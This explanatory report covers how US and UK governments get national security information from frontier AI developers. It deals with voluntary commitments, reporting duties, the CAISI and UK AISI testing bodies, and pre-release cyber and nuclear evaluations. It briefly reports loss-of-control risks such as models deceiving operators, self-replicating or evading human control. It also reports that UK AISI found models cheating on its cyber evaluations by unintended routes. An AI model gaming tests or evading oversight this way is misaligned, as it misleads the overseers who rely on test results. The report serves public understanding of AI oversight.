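# How governments consult frontier AI developers on national security risks

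## What do governments want from frontier AI developers, and how do they ask?

A frontier model is an AI model whose general capabilities are at or near the highest reached at the time. Only a few companies train such models, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, and they are usually the first to learn what a new model can do. Governments that make national security policy on AI therefore have to get much of their information from these companies. Since 2023, officials, especially in the United States and the United Kingdom, have sought it in several ways, from private meetings with chief executives to a reporting requirement under a defence statute. Most of these methods depend on the companies' consent. The reporting requirement was the main exception at the US federal level, and it lasted less than fifteen months.

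### Which models, and which dangers

The Biden administration defined the models it cared about in two ways, by performance and by danger. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024) defined a frontier AI model as "a general-purpose AI system near the cutting-edge of performance", as measured by public benchmarks or similar assessments. As the field advances, a model can stop meeting this definition without becoming any less dangerous. The White House's earlier *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), or Executive Order 14110, defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one with broad training data and at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that performs well, or would after easy modification, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples were helping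 non-experts make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws for powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model still met the definition if its developer added safeguards, meaning training and filters that make it refuse dangerous requests. This seems right, since users find ways around safeguards and someone who steals a model can remove them.

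Theft of a model is a separate danger. Anyone who copies a model's weights, its trained parameters, can use the model without paying to develop it, so the 2024 memorandum treated weights as a target for foreign intelligence services. Loss of control is harder to define. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government described it in terms of abilities that testers could look for: deceiving human operators, replicating without help, and adapting to human attempts to intervene. The government also conceded that some of the risks from advanced AI were "more contentious and polarising" than others.

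The last worry, that a rival state will take the lead, is in tension with the others. The 2024 memorandum warned that the United States could lose ground to strategic competitors if its agencies were slow to adopt AI, but it also told agencies to test models for danger. The government therefore approached the same few companies both to buy their models and to test them.

### What each side knows

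Developers hold their unreleased models, logs of how customers use the released ones, and records of what has gone wrong inside the company. Outsiders can question a public model but cannot see any of this. When the UK set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, most evaluations of the most advanced systems were taking place inside the leading companies, and the UK government wrote that governments and other outsiders could not verify the results. It also found that developers had no clear channels for sharing information with government.

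The companies' knowledge is limited too. ChatGPT surprised Silicon Valley as well as Washington, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review. A developer can miss a capability because nobody has tried a task that would reveal it.

Governments hold secret information that helps testers interpret results. If a model gives a fluent answer about enhancing a pathogen, a tester judging whether it brings an attacker any closer to a weapon has to know which steps are hard and which the open literature already explains. In the nuclear case, much of that knowledge is classified. This is why the UK government argued that only governments can run evaluations on national security matters, and why the 2024 memorandum gave nuclear and radiological testing to the Department of Energy, which could use restricted data. Intelligence agencies may also know which hostile groups are trying to do what.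 Governments can also legally compel companies to act, a power no company has over a government.

A developer may therefore have a dangerous result without recognising it, while the officials who would recognise it do not know that it exists. Closing this gap requires both sides to share information, but developers have reasons to protect commercially confidential material and governments have reasons to keep what they know secret.

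### The channels

The simplest channel is the private briefing. In May 2023 President Biden and Vice President Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the companies then asked for a further meeting on cybersecurity threats and best practices, which the White House hosted. In private, executives can tell officials about plans and worries that they would never publish, and officials can share what they know about threats. But the company chooses what to disclose, and officials usually cannot check it on the spot.

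Governments also consult developers publicly, through requests for comment. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, proposed a reporting rule for AI developers and invited comments. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, asked for broader quarterly reports, a confidential line for workers at the companies and a registry of large aggregations of chips (Chaudhry, 2024, *Request for Comment on BIS Rule*). Public comments are useful for learning about objections, costs and ideas from people outside the firms, but they reveal little about unreleased models because competitors can read them too.

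Governments can get ongoing expert advice from advisory boards. Executive Order 14110 directed the Secretary of Homeland Security to set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, with members from industry, academia and government, to advise on AI in critical infrastructure such as power and water. Such a board can offer considered judgement about a sector or a class of risk, but a seat on it does not oblige a company to open its records.

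Voluntary testing lets officials gather their own evidence about a model instead of relying on the developer's description, because testers choose the tasks and see the answers. The 2024 memorandum directed the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, to seek tests of at least two frontier models before their release. Companies could decline, because the tests were "subject to private sector cooperation". Such tests do not show how a model does on tasks the testers did not think of, or how well the company guards the weights. The UK government admitted from the start that evaluations may miss the limits of a system's capabilities, and said that its institute would not declare any system "safe".

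Governments can legally require companies to report information that tests cannot reveal, such as planned training runs or the location of computing clusters. The reporting requirement in Executive Order 14110 is the main American example. Such reports still rely on the company's own measurements, and they cover only companies and models above the rule's threshold.

Finally, developers file incident notices to tell the authorities that something has gone wrong. CGTN, the Chinese state broadcaster, noted in June 2026 that the European Union's AI Act requires incident reporting for the most powerful models. A notice records how a system behaved in real conditions, which no test fully reproduces. But the authorities receive it only after the event, and only if the company noticed the event and judged it reportable.

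### From promises to a legal duty, 2023 to 2025

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised, among other things, to have their systems tested internally and externally before release, to share information about risks with governments and each other, to protect unreleased model weights, and to report publicly on capabilities and limitations. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the July text applied only to future models more powerful overall than the best then available, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

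Nobody had set up a way to check compliance, so Wang and colleagues tried to check it from outside. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored the 16 companies on what each had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The average for the security of model weights was 17%, with eleven companies scoring zero.

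Only the commitment on public reporting required the companies to publish anything, and companies have good reason not to disclose how they protect their model weights. A company that scored zero may therefore have kept its promise without saying so publicly, as the study acknowledges. The scores also don't show what companies told officials in private. They do show that an outsider could not confirm, from the companies' own documents, that the companies had kept many of their promises.

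The UK government was already making the case for outside testing. Its September progress report, *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), warned of "AI companies marking their own homework". At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, complained that only the developers had so far tested new models for safety (UK government's *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, 2023).

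Official accounts differ somewhat on what the companies promised at Bletchley. In the summit chair's summary, the UK government (2023) reported that countries and companies had "agreed to state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release. The statement from the session itself, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is weaker. In it, the leaders of ten countries and the EU, with ten companies, "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests, and governments accepted a growing role in seeing that external evaluations took place before and after deployment. The statement set no deadline for companies to hand over a model and no minimum level of access. A ministerial statement to the UK Parliament falls between the two, saying that the companies would support independent evaluation of their next models. In all three accounts, the promise was political and no one could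 enforce it.

The UK launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit, building on the earlier taskforce. The institute's job was to test models, do research and pass information between companies and government. It was not a regulator and took no responsibility for release decisions. *National Institutions for AI Safety*, from the Center for AI Safety, lists the UK, the United States and Singapore as countries that had set up such bodies. The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency.

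Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, went further and made reporting compulsory. Its legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a statute of 1950 that gives the president powers over private industry for the sake of national defence. Within 90 days the Secretary of Commerce was to require continuing reports from every company that was developing a dual-use foundation model or showed an intent to develop one. The reports had to cover:

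- training under way or planned, and the measures that protected it from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and possessed the weights, and how the company secured them;
- the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately look for a system's flaws, and what the company had done about them.

Until NIST wrote its guidance on red-teaming, the order required companies to report the results of any red-team tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. This part of the order did not require companies to run any tests, so in the interim a developer that had not tested for a danger had little to report about it.

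The order also needed a trigger that worked before a model existed. No one can measure the capabilities of an untrained model, but a company has to plan its computing power in advance, so the order used computing power as a stand-in. The provisional threshold was 10²⁶ operations in training, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters also had to report if a cluster could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second and met a condition on networking speed. Running at that theoretical maximum, such a cluster would reach the main threshold in a million seconds, or about twelve days, though real clusters run well below their maximum. The stand-in is rough, since a developer that gets the same capability from less computing can fall below the threshold. The order left Commerce to revise the thresholds.

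Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said in January 2024 that the method of collection was a survey under the Defense Production Act, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024). The White House soon claimed, in a fact sheet archived by the American Presidency Project, that agencies had used the act to compel reports, including safety test results. In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but it never took effect. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists it only as a proposal in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).

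The national security memorandum of 24 October 2024, known as NSM-25, addressed a different weakness, the lack of a single point of contact in government. It made the US AI Safety Institute the main contact for developers on testing and gave it the job of telling a developer if an agency found its model dangerous. The National Security Agency was to build classified tests for cyber capabilities. Agencies had to share their results with the institute within 30 days, and the institute had to report to the president every year. All testing of private models remained voluntary. The institute had 180 days to attempt its first two tests, which gave it until April 2025, three months after Biden left office.

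President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) listed it among 78 rescinded actions and ordered a review of all Biden's national security memoranda within 45 days. The revocation ended the presidential instruction to collect the reports, but the voluntary arrangements remained. No one withdrew the 2023 commitments, and the US institute continued under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NSM-25 remained in force until June 2026, when Trump replaced it with his own memorandum. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the old text had burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates". That month Trump also signed Executive Order 14409, which provides for early government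 access to new models on a voluntary basis.

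## Which parts of the US government deal with the developers?

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes CAISI, the renamed AI Safety Institute, as "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. government" for testing and research on commercial AI systems. But CAISI can only test models and report what it finds. Other offices decide how to respond, and they handled most of the discussions when the White House considered an Anthropic model in 2026. Since October, a task force under the Director of National Intelligence has been responsible for coordinating all of these offices.

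### How the safety institute became CAISI

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025, complaining that national security had been used as a cover for censorship and regulation. He told it to focus on demonstrable risks, such as those involving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. He did not list loss of control, which Biden's executive order had included. CAISI also became responsible for examining foreign AI systems for hidden weaknesses and resisting foreign regulation that the department considered burdensome to American companies.

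The center remained part of NIST, and its testing remained voluntary. Two unnamed sources in Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* say its staff test frontier models much as they did under Biden. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on making models follow human intentions.

In July 2025 the White House published America's AI Action Plan, which expanded CAISI's work. CAISI was to evaluate frontier models for national security risks together with their developers, check whether AI from rival countries was introducing back doors or foreign influence into American infrastructure, and study how far Chinese models repeat Communist Party positions. The plan was a policy statement, so it provided no funding and placed no obligations on companies. NIST reports that CAISI renegotiated its existing agreements to reflect the plan and Lutnick's instructions,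 and that by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. That figure appears to combine tests before and after release, and it doesn't show how thorough the tests were.

### Who answers a question about cyber risk?

At least nine US government bodies can claim some responsibility for assessing whether a developer's new model would be dangerous in cyber operations.

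| Body | Where it sits | Its part in the question |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Commerce Department, inside NIST | Tests the model under a voluntary agreement |
| TRAINS Taskforce | Across several agencies; CAISI convenes it | Gives expert feedback on the tests |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Pentagon | Decides, under Executive Order 14409, whether the model is above a classified threshold of cyber capability |
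| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Department of Homeland Security | Helps civilian agencies and infrastructure operators defend the networks that the model could attack |
| National Cyber Director | White House | Advises the president on cyber policy and coordinates it across agencies |
| Office of Science and Technology Policy | White House | Advises on science policy, including how much testing capacity the government needs |
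| Bureau of Industry and Security | Commerce Department | Can require a licence before a company exports the model |
| Nuclear weapons laboratories | Energy Department | Supply classified nuclear expertise and large computers; matter more for nuclear questions than for cyber |
| The rest of the Pentagon | Pentagon | Buys models and may want the same capability for its own operations |

The work of CAISI and the NSA overlaps most. Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. The NSA breaks into foreign networks and protects the government's most sensitive ones, and it judges a model against a threshold that is not public. The two could reach different conclusions about the same model without either making a mistake. CAISI might find that a model is far better than its predecessor at discovering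 software flaws, while the NSA concludes that it adds little to what hostile intelligence services can already do.

The TRAINS Taskforce offers a way to reconcile such answers. The AI Safety Institute set it up in November 2024 with members from the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department and its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security (including CISA), and the National Institutes of Health. Evaluators from across the government can also take part in CAISI's tests. But the taskforce only gives feedback, and its members answer to their own agencies. If the NSA and CAISI disagreed about a model, a more senior official would have to settle the dispute.

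Even when agencies agree that a model is dangerous, they have reasons to want different responses. CISA would want hospitals and power companies to fix the security flaws the model can find. The NSA might prefer to keep some of those flaws secret and use them. The Bureau of Industry and Security can restrict who receives the model, but that would not fix the flaws.

In 2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on Mythos and Fable, two Anthropic models. Transformer describes the decision as technically Commerce's but the outcome of a struggle among people the president listens to, including his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been the president's AI "czar". Transformer also cites a Politico list of the officials in the first discussions of Mythos. The list includes Bessent, Lutnick, National Cyber Director Sean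 Cairncross, Bureau of Industry and Security head Jeffrey Kessler and three White House aides, but nobody from CAISI.

CAISI was involved to some extent. Its director at the time, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on the model's capabilities, and his office seems to have tested the model days before it went offline. The following Monday he held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials. Transformer nonetheless judges that the evaluations had little influence. The deliberations were private, so CAISI's results may have mattered more than outsiders could see. Even so, CAISI was only advising the people who made the decisions, and no agency or company was legally required to follow its advice.

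### Money, people and legal standing

CAISI received $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer puts the year's funding at about $15 million by including half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for improvements to government technology.

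These two figures explain why comparisons with UK AISI differ. CAISI's allocation is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), while Transformer reports that UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding. Both ratios imply a roughly similar British budget, $80 million (eight times $10 million) or $90 million (six times $15 million), so the sources differ on what to count as CAISI's budget. Transformer also reports that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff.

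UK AISI has no regulatory powers either, but it seems to get more done. Transformer points out that OpenAI's published documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. This is an imperfect measure, since companies choose which findings to publish and could not publish any that were classified. UK AISI also has closer ties to the rest of its government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

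CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House forced out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, replaced him that month and stayed for three months, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported his resignation on 21 July. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head, and in November he was still doing both jobs.

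Finding other staff is hard too. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told a House committee in July that people able to test these models can easily earn more in the private sector. He agreed that CAISI could use more resources and wanted it to attract people for temporary "tours of duty". Many of those people will have worked for the companies whose models CAISI tests, and Burns's removal may discourage some from applying.

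The public now learns less from CAISI than it used to. In May the Commerce Department took down, without explanation, part of its website describing the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June, Transformer reports, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. The tests apparently continue, but outsiders can no longer use published results to check a company's claims.

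As far as the available reporting shows, Congress has not put CAISI into law. On 25 June the House Science Committee advanced a bill to do so from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The committee voted unanimously for the bill, H.R. 9363, which would provide $20 million a year. Obernolte thinks CAISI will eventually need about $100 million, and the committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported an amendment for that amount. FedScoop reports that Obernolte withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew exactly what CAISI would need, while Transformer attributes its failure to a House rule that caps what a committee can add to a bill.

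If it passed, the bill would make CAISI harder to abolish and might help it recruit staff. It would not oblige anyone to act on CAISI's findings. The bill also calls for a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST, and some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Energy Department, the State Department or the Pentagon. A broader draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would have CAISI license and oversee private auditors of AI models. Frontier developers would have to hire one of these auditors but would not have to follow its recommendations.

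For now, the executive branch can rearrange CAISI as it likes. On 29 September Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in most official documents, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring. By November CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. More importantly, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. The officials spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the center.

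### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, the week after the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The force reports to Trump and Wiles, according to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, 2026). *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Bessent as members, and *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* (Hindustan Times) adds Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Sacks and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of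 state, take part from outside government.

Clayton is new to intelligence. He spent much of his career as a Wall Street lawyer and chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator, in Trump's first term. The Senate confirmed him as intelligence chief only in July, and he has no background in the technology industry, according to AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). He mostly draws comparisons with regulation. He has pointed to how the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve manage risk, and told CNBC that the government would promote AI and safety together, as it had with aviation. The aviation example somewhat weakens his case. In 1996, after a fatal airliner crash, Congress removed the promotion of air travel from the aviation regulator's mandate because it seemed to conflict with safety.

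Public information about the task force's charter comes mainly from the press. The charter reportedly covers biological threats and risks to finance, energy, transport, farming, emergency services and the water supply. Under it, the task force is to consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to get round safeguards. The task force has 120 days to report to Trump on these risks, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, counts the 120 days from the first meeting on 15 October, when the charter was formally adopted, which would put the deadline at 12 February 2027.

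At that meeting the force agreed to commission a study of AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts. The study will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and dual-use applications; and "model control and accountability", which puts loss of control back on the official agenda. In its account of the meeting, carried in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, the White House also promised a committee on law enforcement and consumer protection, and a system for companies to give the government early warning of breaches and other problems. The force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting, and it began with voluntary arrangements, whatever its charter says about a legal duty to notify.

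*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael will build the warning system and that Clayton and Cairncross will run a working group on the accord. The same week, the force's leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". It isn't clear what law they would invoke against a company that was merely slow to notify them, but in an interview for The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*, Michael vowed to use executive tools, including export controls, against companies that do not cooperate.

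The force does not seem to have published any findings since. On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force to coordinate investigations and lawsuits involving AI and serve as the department's main contact with Clayton's group, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. The Justice Department and Ferguson's FTC can both take companies to court, so a developer that reports an embarrassing incident to Michael may in effect be reporting it to a prosecutor. Unless the new protocols limit how officials can use these reports, company lawyers are likely to advise saying as little as possible.

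CAISI's role is unclear. On 12 October Kupor said that the government was not "just going to sit around and wait" for companies to vouch for their own work, and suggested that independent auditors might report to company boards while officials kept the ability to check, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. To check an audit of a frontier model, officials need people who can test such models. CAISI has these people, but on its present budget it could hardly check every company's audits on top of its existing work.

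Some Democrats doubt that a task force can do the job. Trahan said that it lacked a durable strategy with authority from Congress, and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, questioned whether it would produce concrete protections or serve as public relations. Trahan's objection still stands because a later president could dissolve the task force as easily as Trump revoked Biden's order.

### Should intelligence agencies or a civilian body lead?

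Clayton argues that AI should be treated as a national security matter because the United States has to be first. He told the Wall Street Journal that not being first would increase the risks, "particularly from our adversaries", while leading would make them easier to address. His argument supports building quickly but does not settle who should examine the systems.

There are better reasons to put intelligence agencies in charge. They already have the secret information about threats that testers need, and they can keep a company's weaknesses secret. The Director of National Intelligence also has regular access to the president, and CAISI's experience with Mythos suggests how much such access matters. According to the Associated Press, some people support CAISI's new reporting line for a similar reason. They hope closeness to Trump will bring the center more prominence and perhaps more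 money.

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter calls for executive discretion and secrecy, and overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. Other critics fear that the White House could alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the industry. The intelligence agencies also have a conflict of interest. The NSA uses unknown software flaws, so a company's foreign customers may object if it shows the agency a model that can find them.

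A civilian technical body avoids some of these problems. It can publish its methods, work with company engineers who have no security clearance, and share results with foreign partners such as UK AISI. But CAISI can no longer publish its methods, at least for its assessments, and the Commerce Department has its own conflict of interest because its main mission is economic growth. Some of the lawmakers who want to move CAISI are concerned about this conflict.

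The two approaches can work together. UK AISI, a civilian institute, works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, and American testers already have some of the same links through the TRAINS Taskforce. A sensible division would leave most testing to CAISI and have the NSA and the nuclear laboratories supply the secret knowledge that CAISI lacks. Even then, the people making the decisions can ignore the tests.

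CAISI had little influence on the Mythos decision. If that was because senior officials did not know what its testers had found, a reporting line to the White House should help. If they knew and decided on other grounds, it would mainly give them more control over the testers. The second explanation is somewhat more likely, because Fall was in technical meetings with the officials within days.

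## How does a government test a model before release, and what have the tests found?

CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, can test an unreleased model only if the developer provides it. UK AISI, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, publishes more of its results than CAISI does, so much of what outsiders know about government testing comes from it. In its tests, models' ability to carry out cyberattacks has risen fast. In 2025 the two institutes found weaknesses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards, which the companies then repaired. No public account shows that a test result alone stopped a release.

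### From agreement to access

CAISI's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024 and have since been renegotiated, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. They cover tests before release, further assessment afterwards and joint research. NIST wrote that they would lead to "voluntary product improvements", which suggests that they don't oblige companies to change their models. In its announcement, NIST did not specify a minimum period of access or say what would happen if a company withheld a model.

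The British arrangements are voluntary too. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* gives the work two purposes, which are to inform governments about the risks of AI and to help developers make their systems more secure. Companies probably take part, though no law requires it, because skilled attackers help them find flaws in their systems. Providing that help also gives the testers a reason to stay on good terms with the companies they examine.

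UK AISI began testing unreleased models in the winter of 2023 to 2024, according to its index of posts, *Updates on AISI's work*. In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test models together and to share access, research and staff. Late that year they jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. UK AISI has since added a research agreement with Google DeepMind and a partnership with Microsoft.

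A model's public version refuses many dangerous requests, so a tester who asks it for malware mostly measures its refusals. To learn what the model could do for someone who bypassed its safeguards or stole its weights, the tester needs a version without safeguards, which developers often supply. UK AISI can also switch off a company's cyber classifiers, which are separate filters that block dangerous requests and answers. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the institute had deep, non-public access to OpenAI's GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, including "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual training to refuse. VentureBeat reports that the institute could also see ChatGPT Agent's internal reasoning.

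Testing the safeguards, by contrast, requires the product with its protections switched on. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that government testers worked more effectively when the company gave them deeper access. Seeing which filter blocked a request can help a tester learn more in a short time, whereas a real attacker would not have that access but may have months to experiment.

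### Choosing and scoring the tasks

Testers want tasks with results they can check objectively. In a capture-the-flag challenge, they hide text inside a vulnerable system, and the model passes if it retrieves the text. UK AISI has 95 narrow cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The tasks test skills such as cryptography and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code).

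A model can pass many such tasks and still fail at a real attack, which requires dozens of steps across several machines. UK AISI therefore also uses cyber ranges, simulated networks in which each step makes the next one possible. Its best-known range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The attacker starts with access to the network, so the test does not measure whether a model could break in from outside.

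The testers must also decide how long to let the model work. They set the limit in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and UK AISI allows 100 million for each attempt at the range. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model of April 2026, was still improving when it reached that limit. UK AISI later reported that raising the limits changes both the measured capability of models and the apparent speed of progress. A government that sets the limit too low may therefore get a falsely reassuring result.

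A high score can mislead as well. In July 2026 UK AISI announced that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a model gets the flag by a route that the designers did not intend, the automatic score will not distinguish this from a proper solution, and someone has to read the record of the run. (The ability to find such a route may be worrying in itself, of course, but it is not the ability that the task was built to measure.)

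When the runs are over, the testers report to the developer. What the public learns depends on the institute, the company and the subject.

### Why nuclear tests need secret knowledge

Companies can test for some biological risks without the government's help, because virologists work in universities, publish their methods and can discuss the right answers to test questions with a company. OpenAI tests its models on 322 questions about problems in virology experiments. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions for SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. Thirty-six experts who took the test averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, the company's most capable model when it was released, scored 55.8%.

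Much of the knowledge about nuclear weapons is classified, so a company's engineers can compare a model's answer about weapon design with published physics but not with a working design. They cannot tell whether the answer is a confidently worded mistake that would waste an attacker's time, or whether the model has combined scattered public facts into something the government keeps secret.

Secrecy complicates the later stages too. Good test questions would show an outsider which steps in making a weapon are hard, so the government may have to keep the questions to itself. Telling the company exactly which sentence in the model's answer was correct would also disclose a secret, so the company may get only a general warning. Its engineers would then have to improve the safeguards without knowing exactly what they are trying to block.

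Tests that involve secret information have to be run in classified settings, which CAISI's agreements allow. The developer has to trust the government with a very valuable model, and possibly with its weights. The public has to take the results on trust, because a useful report on a model's nuclear capabilities would often be dangerous to publish.

### A network attack in 32 steps

Mythos Preview's results drew attention because it was the first model to complete The Last Ones. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16 steps. Mythos Preview also succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

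A month later the institute tested a newer version. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, quotes the institute's report that this version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial control equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed Cooling Tower before.

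Ten attempts per version is a small sample. Together, the two versions completed The Last Ones in nine of twenty attempts. If they were equally capable, the newer one would still get six or more of those nine completions by chance nearly one time in five. The Cooling Tower result makes a real improvement much more likely, although the earlier version's failure there was hard to interpret because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network and never reached the industrial equipment the range was meant to test.

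In a long attack, a small improvement in a model's reliability at each step can also greatly raise its completion rate. If a model had the same probability *p* of getting through each of the 32 steps, it would complete the range with probability *p*³². A completion rate of 30% would then correspond to a *p* of about 96%, and a rate of 60% to about 98%. This is a rough model, because real steps differ in difficulty and a model can try again after a failure, but it helps explain how a capability that seemed absent in one model can appear in the next.

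Other developers were close behind. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch, and passed 71.4% of the expert-level tasks in UK AISI's advanced suite. Mythos Preview scored 68.6% in the same comparison, rather than the 73% in the institute's earlier post. This suggests that the tasks or the scoring method had changed, so a difference of a few points between two models means little.

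UK AISI tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete on their own. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than the revised trend predicted. The institute could not tell whether this reflected a faster trend or a one-time jump.

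After Mythos Preview completed the range, UK AISI concluded that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access. The institute drew no stronger conclusion because its ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. In a well-run network, an intruder who triggers an alarm may be removed partway through the attack, whereas the model could carry on in the simulation. The institute also warned that undefended ranges would soon be too easy to distinguish between the strongest models, and it planned to build defended ones.

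### Chinese models

CAISI's most detailed public results concern Chinese models. It can test an open-weight model without the developer's agreement because anyone can download the weights. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). According to Digital Today, the evaluation used nine benchmarks across five areas and placed the model roughly level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025.

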